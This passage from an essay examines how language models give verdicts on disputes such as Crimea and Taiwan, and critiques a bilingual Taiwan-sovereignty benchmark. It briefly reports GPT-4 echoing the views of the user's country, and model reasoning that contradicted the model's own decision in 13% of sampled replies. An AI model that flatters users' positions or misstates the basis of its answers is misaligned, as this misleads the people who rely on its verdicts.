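If a user wants a verdict, a model can give one and state the values behind it. For example, it could answer that Ukraine has the better claim to Crimea if recognised borders matter more than historical ties. Someone who rejects that condition can still check whether the conclusion follows from it, and the model should give the same conditional answer in Russian and Ukrainian. In Massimi's terms, stating the values makes the context of assessment explicit.

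Fixing a model's values may also make it harder to sway. Hwang and colleagues found that retelling a dilemma to stress certain values changed more than a third of decisions. Existing techniques meant to make models more objective or stable didn't substantially reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. They then steered the models' internal activity towards a fixed set of values, which consistently reduced the number of changed decisions. This shows that a model can apply values more steadily, but it doesn't show that the values are good.

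Somebody still has to choose the values. If the developer does, one company's values could influence the verdicts that millions of people receive. If users do, the model may simply repeat their own opinions, as GPT-4 tended to when it answered as a citizen of a claimant country. The values a model states may also differ from those behind its answer. In Elkins and Chun's sample, the reasoning contradicted the decision in 13% of the replies.

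People who test models can also state their own values. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and a reply passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided phrases such as "province of China". The questions range from who the president is to whether Taiwan is a country, so the score combines facts with a position in the dispute. Qwen3 Max was perfectly consistent but failed every question in both languages. To avoid rewarding models like this, Ko multiplies consistency by the lower of a model's Chinese and English scores, which gives Qwen3 Max a zero.

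Ko's criteria are clear, but the conclusions are less secure. The paper reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but at least four had the same score in both languages. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, and Ko suggests that its developers deliberately aimed Beijing's position at English speakers. But the Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which may have led the model to answer as it would for a Taiwanese reader. Repeating the test in the simplified characters used in mainland China would help separate these explanations. Because Ko published the criteria, someone who accepts Beijing's claim could grade the same replies by the opposite standard. That person would rank the models differently but could agree with Ko about what each model had written.
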